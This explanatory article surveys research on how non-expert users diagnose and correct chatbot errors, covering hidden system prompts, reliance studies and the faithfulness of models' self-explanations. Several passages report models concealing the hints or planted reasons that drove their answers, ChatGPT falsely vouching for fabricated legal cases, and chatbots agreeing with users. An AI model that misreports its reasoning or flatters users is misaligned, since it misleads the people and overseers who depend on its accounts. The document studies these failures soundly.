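# How non-expert users can understand and correct the behaviour of language models

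## What a user sees of a language model and what stays hidden

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the passage is complete. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, agents that carry out tasks by searching, clicking or sending email, and some robots. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Most of these people are non-expert users, meaning they have no training in how developers build the models.

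A non-expert user sees little besides the model's output. When the output is wrong, the user has to notice the error from the text or action alone, then try to correct it, usually by writing more text. Developers and researchers offer aids such as explanations, confidence statements, links to sources, saved instructions and sliders. The questions for each aid are whether it helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones and whether, when people correct the model, the behaviour they had in mind changes. The answers depend on what happens between the typed question and the reply.

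### From the question to the answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), people answered questions such as "Is it illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado?" with ChatGPT's help. The model reads much more than the question, because the chatbot's software first places the question inside a longer document called the context, which is all the text a model reads before it produces its next word.

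OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says a context can include system messages from OpenAI, messages from the application's developer, the user's own messages, the model's earlier replies, and results from tools such as web search. Saved notes about the user may also be included. Users typically see their own messages, the replies and some of the tool results, but they may not know that the system and developer messages exist.

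The industry calls those two kinds of hidden instructions system prompts. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 of them from official releases and public collections, some of which hold leaked prompts. The prompts tell the model what role to play, what tone to take, which tools it has and what to refuse. Nine published by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, averaged 11,714 characters, about 250 times the length of the rainwater question. Most providers keep their prompts confidential, and many instruct the model not to reveal them. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

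*Prompt Governance?* (2026) points out that providers can also rewrite these instructions at short notice. In July 2025 xAI deleted a line permitting politically incorrect claims from the instructions of its chatbot Grok, put a similar line back three days later, and made further changes three days after that. Outsiders could follow the edits because xAI publishes these instructions, which they could not do with most chatbots. Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 people, of whom 43% knew that system prompts exist, 45% had suspected something of the kind and 12% had no idea. Awareness in the wider public is probably lower, since 44% of these respondents used AI at least daily and, on average, they rated their own knowledge of it at 62 out of 100.

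The context also has a maximum size. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds it, the software cuts parts of the history and tends to keep the newest and most relevant ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this has happened or which parts remain in the context.

Next the software divides the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through the model's layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The transformation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. A large model has billions of them. The weights stay the same from one request to another, but the activations change. An activation is the list of numbers the model holds at one layer for one piece of text. Ordinary chat windows don't display activations, and a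 user would learn little from the raw numbers. Even specialists find them hard to decode, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier tools for decoding them as producing output that only trained researchers could interpret.

After the last layer, the model has a probability for every token that could come next. For example, "No" might have a probability of 60% and "Yes" 25%. The software usually picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again for the next one. The user sees the chosen token but not the probabilities. This random choice is one reason the same question can get different answers.

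Many current models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, producing both token by token. Users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models see at most a summary of this trace. OpenAI says it withholds the full text because it may contain material that would break the company's rules for answers, and because competitors might benefit from it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, the readable text is always a summary written by a different model, and applications using Anthropic's newer models receive a summary only if the developer asks for one.

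Some of what stays hidden is outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Some systems include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. If the system refused to answer the rainwater question, the user could not tell from the screen whether the weights, a hidden instruction or a filter caused the refusal.

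### Why there is no line of code to inspect

When a tax program applies the wrong rate, a programmer can search for the line of code that contains the rate and change it. A language model has no such line for Colorado's water law on rain barrels, because no one types in that rule. Developers write the code that trains and runs the network, but the model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are set during training. First, in pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each mistake. Then, in post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

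A model also uses the same weights, which are numbers, for every task, whether it is answering a question about rainwater, translating a letter or planning a holiday. Training aimed at one wrong answer can therefore change other answers that nobody was checking. Developers face this difficulty too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models do not yet fully follow its published rules. One is that a model can give the right outputs during training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

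Published rules for how a model should behave let a user judge whether an odd behaviour is deliberate, but they cannot show what caused a particular answer. Hidden instructions and filters are a partial exception to this limit. Because people write them, someone could in principle find a fault by reading through them, but users cannot do this while they are kept confidential.

### Three things people mean by an explanation

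Suppose the chatbot replies that collecting rainwater in Colorado is legal within limits, and the user asks why. The chatbot might cite the state law that has let households keep two rain barrels since 2016. This is a justification, meaning text that argues the answer is correct. The user can check it against the statute without knowing anything about language models. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" in this everyday sense, and they add that such text need not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

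An account of how the model produced the output might instead include a state agency's page that a web search put into the context, or a saved note that the user lives in Denver and has a garden. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output. Asking the model for a faithful explanation is unreliable, because a model can write a fluent but false account of its own workings.

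People may also want to know what would change the answer, such as whether it would be different for a farm, without the saved note, or if the question had been "Is it legal?" A user can test this by changing one thing and asking again, but a single retry proves little because the model picks its words partly at random.

An explanation can accurately report how a model reached an answer even when the answer is wrong. For example, a model might wrongly answer "illegal" because its search returned a page from before 2016, and a faithful explanation would name that page. A model can also give a sound justification for an answer it reached some other way. Users deciding whether to accept an answer need a justification they can check. To stop an error from recurring, they need to know what caused it, or at least what would change it.

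### Where a correction can act

A user who has found the error can try to correct it in several places, and they differ in how far the correction carries.

| Place | What changes | How long it lasts | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | The user edits the text or asks for a fresh draw | That answer only | Any user |
| The conversation | The user's objection joins the context | Until the chat ends or the software cuts that part | Any user |
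| Saved instructions | The software adds a stored note to the context of later chats | Until someone edits or deletes the note | Users of products with this feature |
| Activations | Someone alters the numbers while the model is calculating | As long as the alteration stays on | Developers, and people who run a downloadable model themselves |
| Weights | Further training changes the model itself | Until the next change to the model, for everyone who uses it | Developers, and people who retrain a downloadable model |

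Ordinary users work in the top three rows, where a correction changes the text but not the weights. An error about rain barrels that a user has corrected in one chat can therefore return in the next. Activation steering, which changes a model's output by adding a chosen direction to its activations, needs access that chat products do not normally give. Users can affect the weights only indirectly. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models if a setting permits it, but users cannot direct what the training does with a particular complaint.

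Saved instructions have the widest effect of the three, and they are harder to keep track of than a single list of notes. In ChatGPT they include custom instructions, which the user writes, and saved memories, which the software may also create by itself. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files and connected email. The user can open a summary of what the system remembers and correct it, but the summary may leave things out. The "Sources" list that sometimes appears under a reply may also omit some of the factors that shaped the reply. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention a fact less often but leaves the original source in place. A user could therefore correct the summary and still have the old information in the context.

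A model can also receive a user's correction in full and not follow it because it conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and, last, defaults such as tone and style. A user's request for shorter answers should therefore override a default, but it fails if the application's developer has told the model to give long ones. Users can't see the developer's message, so they may conclude that the model has misunderstood and keep rephrasing the request. Products that let people build their own chatbot let them write a system prompt, but it still ranks below the platform's instructions.

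In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, 79% of participants wanted some control over system prompts. Only 8% wanted to edit them without restriction; setting preferences and choosing among preset options were more popular.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

To study whether users notice errors, researchers watch what people do with advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. Trust makes it more likely, but a programmer in a hurry can accept insecure code from a model without trusting it much.

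*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports experimental figures for all four outcomes. Participants could follow or override advice from an AI system that was correct in 75% of trials.

| Share of all trials | Advice correct | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted it | 54.2% (appropriate reliance) | 15.3% (overreliance) |
| Participant rejected it | 20.8% (underreliance) | 9.7% (appropriate reliance) |

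Participants accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice in 63.9% of cases, whereas accepting all the advice would have scored 75%. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they accepted 72% of the correct advice and 61% of the wrong, but that gap is narrow.

An aid improves people's judgement only if it widens the gap between how often they accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. In one condition of the experiment, participants accepted 67.8% of correct advice and rejected 43.8% of wrong advice. In another, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. Appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, rose from about 62% to 67% of trials merely because participants became more willing to accept advice and most of it was right. Had the system been right in only 40% of trials, the same change in acceptance rates would have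 lowered appropriate reliance slightly, from about 53% to 52%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance, argues that counting how often people agree with an AI is even less informative, because agreement alone does not show whether the person was right to agree.

The table suits questions with one checkable answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that much of what language models write is partly correct, or concerns personal and creative choices with no agreed standard. Even a reply to the rainwater question can fit neither column, if it gets the two-barrel limit right but the year of the law wrong.

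## Why non-experts misdiagnose failures

### One wrong answer, five possible causes

Suppose Maria, who lives in Colorado, asks a chatbot how much rainwater she can store in barrels. It replies, "You can store up to 55 gallons." The state allows a household two barrels with a combined capacity of 110 gallons. At least five faults could have produced this reply.

| Cause | What happened | What would fix it |
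|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Training left the model without a reliable figure for the limit, and 55 gallons, a common barrel size, was a likely way to continue | Paste in the text of the law, or turn on web search |
| Misread request | The model treated the question as one about how much a barrel holds | Ask for the legal limit per household |
| False guess about the user | Maria had mentioned a balcony, so the model answered for someone with room for one barrel | Say that she has a garden and two barrels |
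| Earlier error | Ten messages ago the model wrote that the law allows one barrel, and that sentence is still in the context | Start a new chat, or correct the earlier sentence |
| Bad source | A web search put a shop's page with the wrong limit into the context | Give the model the state's own page |

A fix for one cause often does nothing for another. If Maria suspects a misreading and asks for "the legal limit", she may get 55 gallons again because the shop's page is still in the context. She might then conclude that the model lacks information about Colorado law, although it would have answered correctly without the search. If she writes that the limit is 110 gallons, the chatbot will probably agree whatever the cause was, so she won't learn why the first answer was wrong.

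She could narrow down the causes by checking any sources the chatbot lists, then asking the same question in a new chat, then rewording it, repeating each test a few times, but few people would do all that for a question about a rain barrel.

### Folk theories of chatbots

Most people explain a chatbot's failures using what they already believe a chatbot is. Researchers call these informal explanations folk theories. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites user studies in which people confused generating text with searching for it, and misunderstood what each kind of memory in a product stores. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, attributed intentions and social motives to the model. According to *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), long-term users also switch between theories, treating the model as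 a tool or as a person depending on which risk they are trying to manage.

A user's folk theory of how a chatbot works leads them to favour one diagnosis. If Maria thinks the chatbot looks everything up, she will suspect a bad web page even when no search took place. If she thinks of it as a listener, she will suspect her own wording and rephrase. Either theory leads to the right diagnosis when it happens to match the cause, which is probably why people keep it.

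It is hard to tell how common such mistakes are. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found at least one possible misconception in 450 of 754 programming chats (60%), such as expecting web access from an assistant that had none. But a language model had picked out all 754 chats as likely cases, so 60% is not the rate among all users. The researchers also had to infer what people believed from what they typed.

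### Trying things until one works

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2023) describes a study in which ten people with little experience of writing prompts tried to improve a chatbot. The chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was supposed to talk a home cook through a recipe. Participants wrote instructions in plain English, chatted with the bot and revised the instructions. The design tool also let them test systematically whether a fix for one conversation caused problems in others.

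The non-experts mostly worked opportunistically, changing the wording when they noticed a fault and moving on once it had gone away. They took one success as proof that an instruction worked and one failure as proof that the model could not do the task. They also carried over expectations from teaching people. For example, they preferred telling the chatbot what to do over showing it examples of good replies, although examples often worked better with models of that period.

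A study of ten people can show that these habits exist but not how common they are, and GPT-3 followed instructions far less reliably than current models do. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) reports similar difficulties in a larger experiment, in which 120 beginning programmers described tasks for a model to turn into code. They solved 57% of the problems, usually after several attempts.

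The clearest recent evidence comes from people trained to write prompts and evaluate a model's output. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 87 university educators through an online course that taught these skills. The educators built 214 chatbots, and the researchers collected the conversations people had with the chatbots between February 2025 and July 2026. The educators repeatedly tested and revised only 14% of the chatbots. Every prompt that went beyond the course's blank template described something the chatbot should do, but fewer than 10% of these prompts dealt with the risk that it would make things up. Thirty-six of the chatbots reached students or staff, and the educators' tests had missed 74% of the adversarial use that followed.

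Some of this neglect may have been sensible, since most of the chatbots never reached an outside user and an educator finishing a course assignment has little reason to test for long. Still, it is the same habit seen in 2023. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) compares this habit to overfitting, which means tuning a system to the cases one has seen without checking it on new ones.

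Short lessons do not clearly make non-experts better at prompting. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) randomly assigned 55 engineering students to a 45-minute lesson on either writing prompts or reading code. Scores on a prompting test rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting lesson and 1.1 after the code-reading lesson, but the difference was not statistically significant in this small sample. Confidence in prompting rose by 35.4 and 21.9 points respectively, a statistically significant difference. The students who studied code became much more confident in their prompting, though their scores barely rose.

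### The gulf of envisioning

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) offers an account of why people fall back on trial and error. Older design theory describes two gulfs between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of getting the machine to do something, and the gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of working out what it did. A chatbot narrows the gulf of execution, because the user only has to write down what they want. But the user must now turn a vague goal into a prompt that will produce a good result, and the paper calls the distance between goal and prompt the gulf of envisioning.

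Their example is a user who types "Write a toast for Taylor" and gets something generic. A fuller prompt would explain that Taylor is the user's best friend and is retiring, and would ask for five minutes of warmth with a joke and a mention of golf. Three gaps stand between the short prompt and the long one:

- **The capability gap** is not knowing what the task should be. Cutting two pages to one, for instance, involves many choices about what to keep. A person doing the work makes those choices along the way, but a chatbot user has to make them in advance or leave them to the model.
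- **The instruction gap** is not knowing how to ask. The user cannot foresee how the toast will change if the prompt asks for "heartfelt" instead of "funny".
- **The intentionality gap** is not knowing what to expect. Someone who has not planned a toast has no picture of a good one to hold the draft against.

The intentionality gap makes failures hardest to diagnose. Maria can at least check the model's output against a statute, but a user who dislikes the toast and cannot say what is missing cannot tell whether the model is incapable of writing a better one or lacked information. That user may accept the draft, or polish its sentences when a different approach would have worked better.

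This account is an argument from cognitive psychology, supported by an analysis of existing products. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance Beats Style*, tested something close to the instruction gap on beginning programmers. They found that prompts failed more because students left out information the model needed than because students lacked technical vocabulary. Lists of recommended prompt wording are therefore unlikely to help much. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as an open problem, and calls for both better interfaces and models that understand their users better.

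### Predicting what a model will get right

People also judge how well a model will handle a new question by how it handled earlier ones. When Maria decides whether to ask the chatbot about her taxes, she has little else to go on.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 tasks, including law, arithmetic and moral reasoning. With randomly chosen pairs of questions, people usually kept their original estimate. Their revisions followed a pattern regular enough for BERT, a small language model,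 to learn. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that did not, BERT could tell which was which about 81% of the time.

A model's abilities need not follow the pattern people expect. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly calculated an economic quantity but then failed a basic arithmetic problem. People who saw the correct economics answer had become more confident that the model would get the arithmetic right.

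A stronger model can do worse in use when people overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model can answer more questions correctly. But a user who assumes it is good at mathematics will also give it single-variable problems, so a larger share of the answers they receive will be wrong than with the first model.

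To test real models, they scored people's expectations with the formula

*y·b* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the probability a person assigns to the model answering correctly, *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. High confidence gives a high score when the model is right and a score near zero when it is wrong. A person who weighs errors this way should rely on the model only if *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1) but the worst at 99% (0.379, compared with 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca).

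That reversal suggests that a capable model can lead people to trust it too much when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence is modest, because the scores at 99% are close together and the values of *b* came from BERT's estimates of what people would believe, not from people using GPT-4.

People mispredict what an AI can do partly because they expect it to find the same tasks hard that humans do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people draw strong conclusions about an AI's ability when it fails at tasks humans find easy or succeeds at tasks humans find hard. In a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, users lost more trust when an answer was less similar to the one they had expected, even though the answers compared were equally uninformative. People also tend to assume that a single general ability underlies everything an AI does. Participants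 in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's skills at different tasks to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

A later experiment found less evidence that how hard a task is for humans affects their reaction to AI errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than errors on hard ones, and the difference was not significant.

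The bids also dropped surprisingly little, by only 6 cents. A risk-neutral participant who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would have bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, so some may have doubted themselves more than the tool.

Direct tests also suggest that people are poor at predicting how AI systems will perform. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a test by the researcher Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance. It also cites work showing that human predictions become less reliable as AI systems become more capable.

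### Do better models remove the problem?

Better models make fewer errors, even with clumsy prompts, so users have fewer to diagnose. *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (2026) describes a workshop in which students wrote prompts for a navigation task. A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, completed the task without penalties such as collisions in 55.7% of cases, compared with 18.7% for a model without that step. The instructor had to teach different habits for the two models, because the weaker one needed step-by-step guidance while the reasoning model did well with a short description. Users who have learned to work around one model's faults may therefore have to unlearn those habits when they switch models.

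For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had AI models label 100,000 English conversations that people held with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The labels marked a failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Some of these users may have noticed the failure, since someone who spots an error and closes the window leaves the same record as someone who believes it. Many of the conversations also contained only one message from the user. Among longer conversations with a failure, 50% showed no sign that the user had noticed.

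Potts and Sudhof then had four models from 2025 and early 2026 write new replies to 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10% for the newer models. They add that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user was present to object to the new replies, so the replay cannot show whether people would notice these failures. The types of problems that went away are more informative, and the table shows them by comparing the original replies with those of one newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

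| Problem | Original replies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Drifts off topic | 3.7% | 0% |
| Conversation stalls | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Answers without asking for needed clarification | 39.5% | 21.7% |
| Makes an assumption without stating it | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Delivers more than the user asked for | 17.2% | 27.9% |

Stalling and drifting, which any reader would notice, have nearly vanished. Unstated assumptions, which lead to misread requests and false guesses about the user, have fallen by only about a third. The typical remaining error is therefore probably harder to spot, although these figures come from AI labels rather than tests of what people notice.

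Even so, users miss fewer failures in total because fewer occur. This holds even if they miss every remaining failure, provided that they used to miss at least a quarter of the old ones. It also assumes that people keep asking the same questions, but they may well ask harder or riskier ones of a model that seldom fails.

The least skilled users are the least likely to object when a model fails. A second study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), used an AI model to rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 conversations from 2023 to 2025. Among the most skilled users, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 59% of those failures were visible in what the user wrote. Among the least skilled, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and 12% of those failures were visible. The skilled users set harder tasks, which helps explain their higher failure rate. Part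 of the gap in visibility comes from the method, because the AI model counted pushing back and refining as signs of skill, and pushing back also makes a failure visible. Even so, a developer who relies on complaints to find faults will hear mostly from skilled users, who need the least help.

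## Whether a model's account of its own behaviour is true

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask why it gave that answer. When Maria asks this about the 55 gallons, the chatbot adds her question to the context, and the model writes its reply one token at a time, as it wrote the first answer. The reply might be, "Colorado allows each household one 55-gallon barrel." The model can write this without consulting the computation that produced the first answer. If the figure came from a shop's page, the model may mention the page or give another reason that sounds just as plausible.

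### Sarkar's argument

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's account of why it produced an output is not an explanation. A real explanation would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations involved, and according to Sarkar, the model has no access to these when it writes its account. Sarkar calls such an account an exoplanation, meaning text that has the form of an explanation but comes from outside the process it describes. Asking for the answer and the reasons in a single message may change or even improve the answer, but the reasons still have no special connection to what produced it.

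Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. ChatGPT produced this reply by the same process that had produced the made-up cases, so the reply was no more reliable.

The argument probably goes too far in one respect, because the activations for earlier text remain available while a language model continues a conversation, and the calculation for each new token can draw on them. Some information about the first computation is therefore available when the model writes its explanation, but researchers have to test whether the model uses it.

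### The hint test

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they can't check the model's explanation against the true cause. The hint test gets around this by introducing a cause. The researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

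*CRoS* (2026) runs the test on questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. The score is the share of switches to that wrong answer in which the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint's influence. If the model switches on 50 questions and the trace acknowledges the hint's influence on 20 of them, the score is 40%.

Models did poorly in early tests of whether they report what influenced their answers. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models example questions in which the correct answer always came first. The models picked up this bias, but their written reasoning did not mention it, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Reasoning models did somewhat better. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested three of them using a black square next to one option as a hint. They mentioned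 the square in 17% to 35% of the cases where it had changed their answer, compared with 3% for the best model without a reasoning step. Anthropic's tests later in 2025 found disclosure rates of 25% for its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. The models were least likely to acknowledge a hint when it was their own earlier answer (35.5%) or the user's opinion (53.9%). Both kinds of hint are common in ordinary chats, where the model has often already given an answer and the user has often shown a preference.

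A keyword search in the same study found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. A user who reads only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements. The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on how the cases are scored. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

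The test also becomes less useful as models improve, because it needs a model that follows bad hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it had no workable test of faithful reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Newer models still follow some planted hints, but outsiders can often read only a summary of their reasoning, which makes the scores hard to compare.

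### Asking the model directly

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put Maria's question to the model in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, whereas most hint tests only examine the reasoning trace. They gave three downloadable reasoning models 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Albert Einstein normally appeared in over 99% of the lists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave Einstein out. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name, and others were extreme, such as that the model hated humans. In most cases Einstein disappeared from the list, and the researchers asked the model why.

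| Model | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

When the models did not disclose the inserted reason, they gave other reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Hao and colleagues counted a reply as disclosure only if it both restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own, so the true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher. Inserting a sentence is also an artificial way to cause an omission. But the cause was written in plain words in the trace, which should make it easier to report than one that exists only in activations.

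A more specific question may get a more useful reply. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the model mentioned hints based on the user's opinion in its reasoning in 43.6% of cases. When the researchers asked directly whether it had seen the hint, it said yes in 89.1% of cases. Maria might therefore learn more by asking "Did you use a shop's website?" than by asking "Why?". A yes would still be weak evidence, because chatbots tend to agree with the user and can see a page without relying on it.

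### The prediction test

The hint test works only for causes that researchers have planted. The prediction test can be applied to almost any explanation. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, reason that a good explanation should let a person work out how the model will answer related questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Someone who relies on this explanation will expect a "yes" for penguins too. Here is how the scoring would work with five follow-up questions:

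| Can they fly? | Prediction from the explanation | Model's actual answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penguins | Yes | No | No |
| Ostriches | Yes | No | No |
| Bats | None, since bats are not birds | Yes | Not counted |

Two of the four predictions match, so the explanation's precision is 50%. The model answered all five questions correctly, yet its explanation was a poor guide to what it would do.

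Chen and colleagues asked crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test to make such predictions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On yes/no questions about general knowledge, precision ranged from 77% to 84%. The researchers also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was. Different people's ratings agreed moderately with one another (0.39) but had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01). Readers therefore cannot use how convincing an explanation sounds to judge whether it predicts a model's behaviour.

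Precision has a flaw as a measure, because people might have predicted many of the answers without any explanation. Mayne and colleagues correct for this with the formula

(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

where *a* is the share of correct predictions with the explanation and *b* the share without it. If predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, and the score is 30%. A score of 0 means that the explanation did not help, and a negative score means that it misled.

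Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as judging from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease. The scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide. But depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

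The predictors in that study were language models, and people seem to gain less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a score of about 5% by the formula above. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people gave up a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. The study was small and used an older model, but it suggests that people who use explanations to decide when to trust a chatbot may become overconfident.

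### Can models report their own internal states?

Some researchers look for introspection more directly, by changing a model's activations and checking whether its reports change too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey, uses a method called concept injection. The researcher adds a direction that stands for some concept to the activations and asks whether the model notices anything. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

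- It describes the internal state correctly.
- It would change if the state changed.
- The model did not infer the state from text it had already written.
- The model registered the state internally before putting it into words.

A model that correctly calls itself a language model because training taught it to do so fails this definition.

Lindsey concludes that models can sometimes track such changes, but accepts that some of their apparent introspection is invented. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports the first claim. In its experiments, changing a model's activations changed the model's reports, even though the visible text stayed the same. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that Lindsey's conclusion is too strong, because introspection requires the model to represent something about its own processing, such as "I produced this answer by guessing",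 and a report is not introspective if the model could have worked it out from the input alone.

Models may have only a narrow ability to report their own internal states. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's activations to put it into an artificial "pain state". The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. With training, the model could name the state without error. But when researchers simply asked about it, in several different ways, the model reported it no more often than in matched comparison runs, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

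Other studies test whether a model's account of itself contains information that an outsider couldn't get by observing the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed. In one study it covers, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests some self-knowledge.

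Even the positive results don't show that a model can do what Maria needs. Noticing a concept that a researcher has injected is much simpler than tracing a figure of 55 gallons to one of several web pages.

### Training models to explain themselves and admit faults

If models do not give faithful explanations by default, developers could train them to. That training requires examples in which the cause of an answer is known. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds such examples automatically. An AI investigator looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

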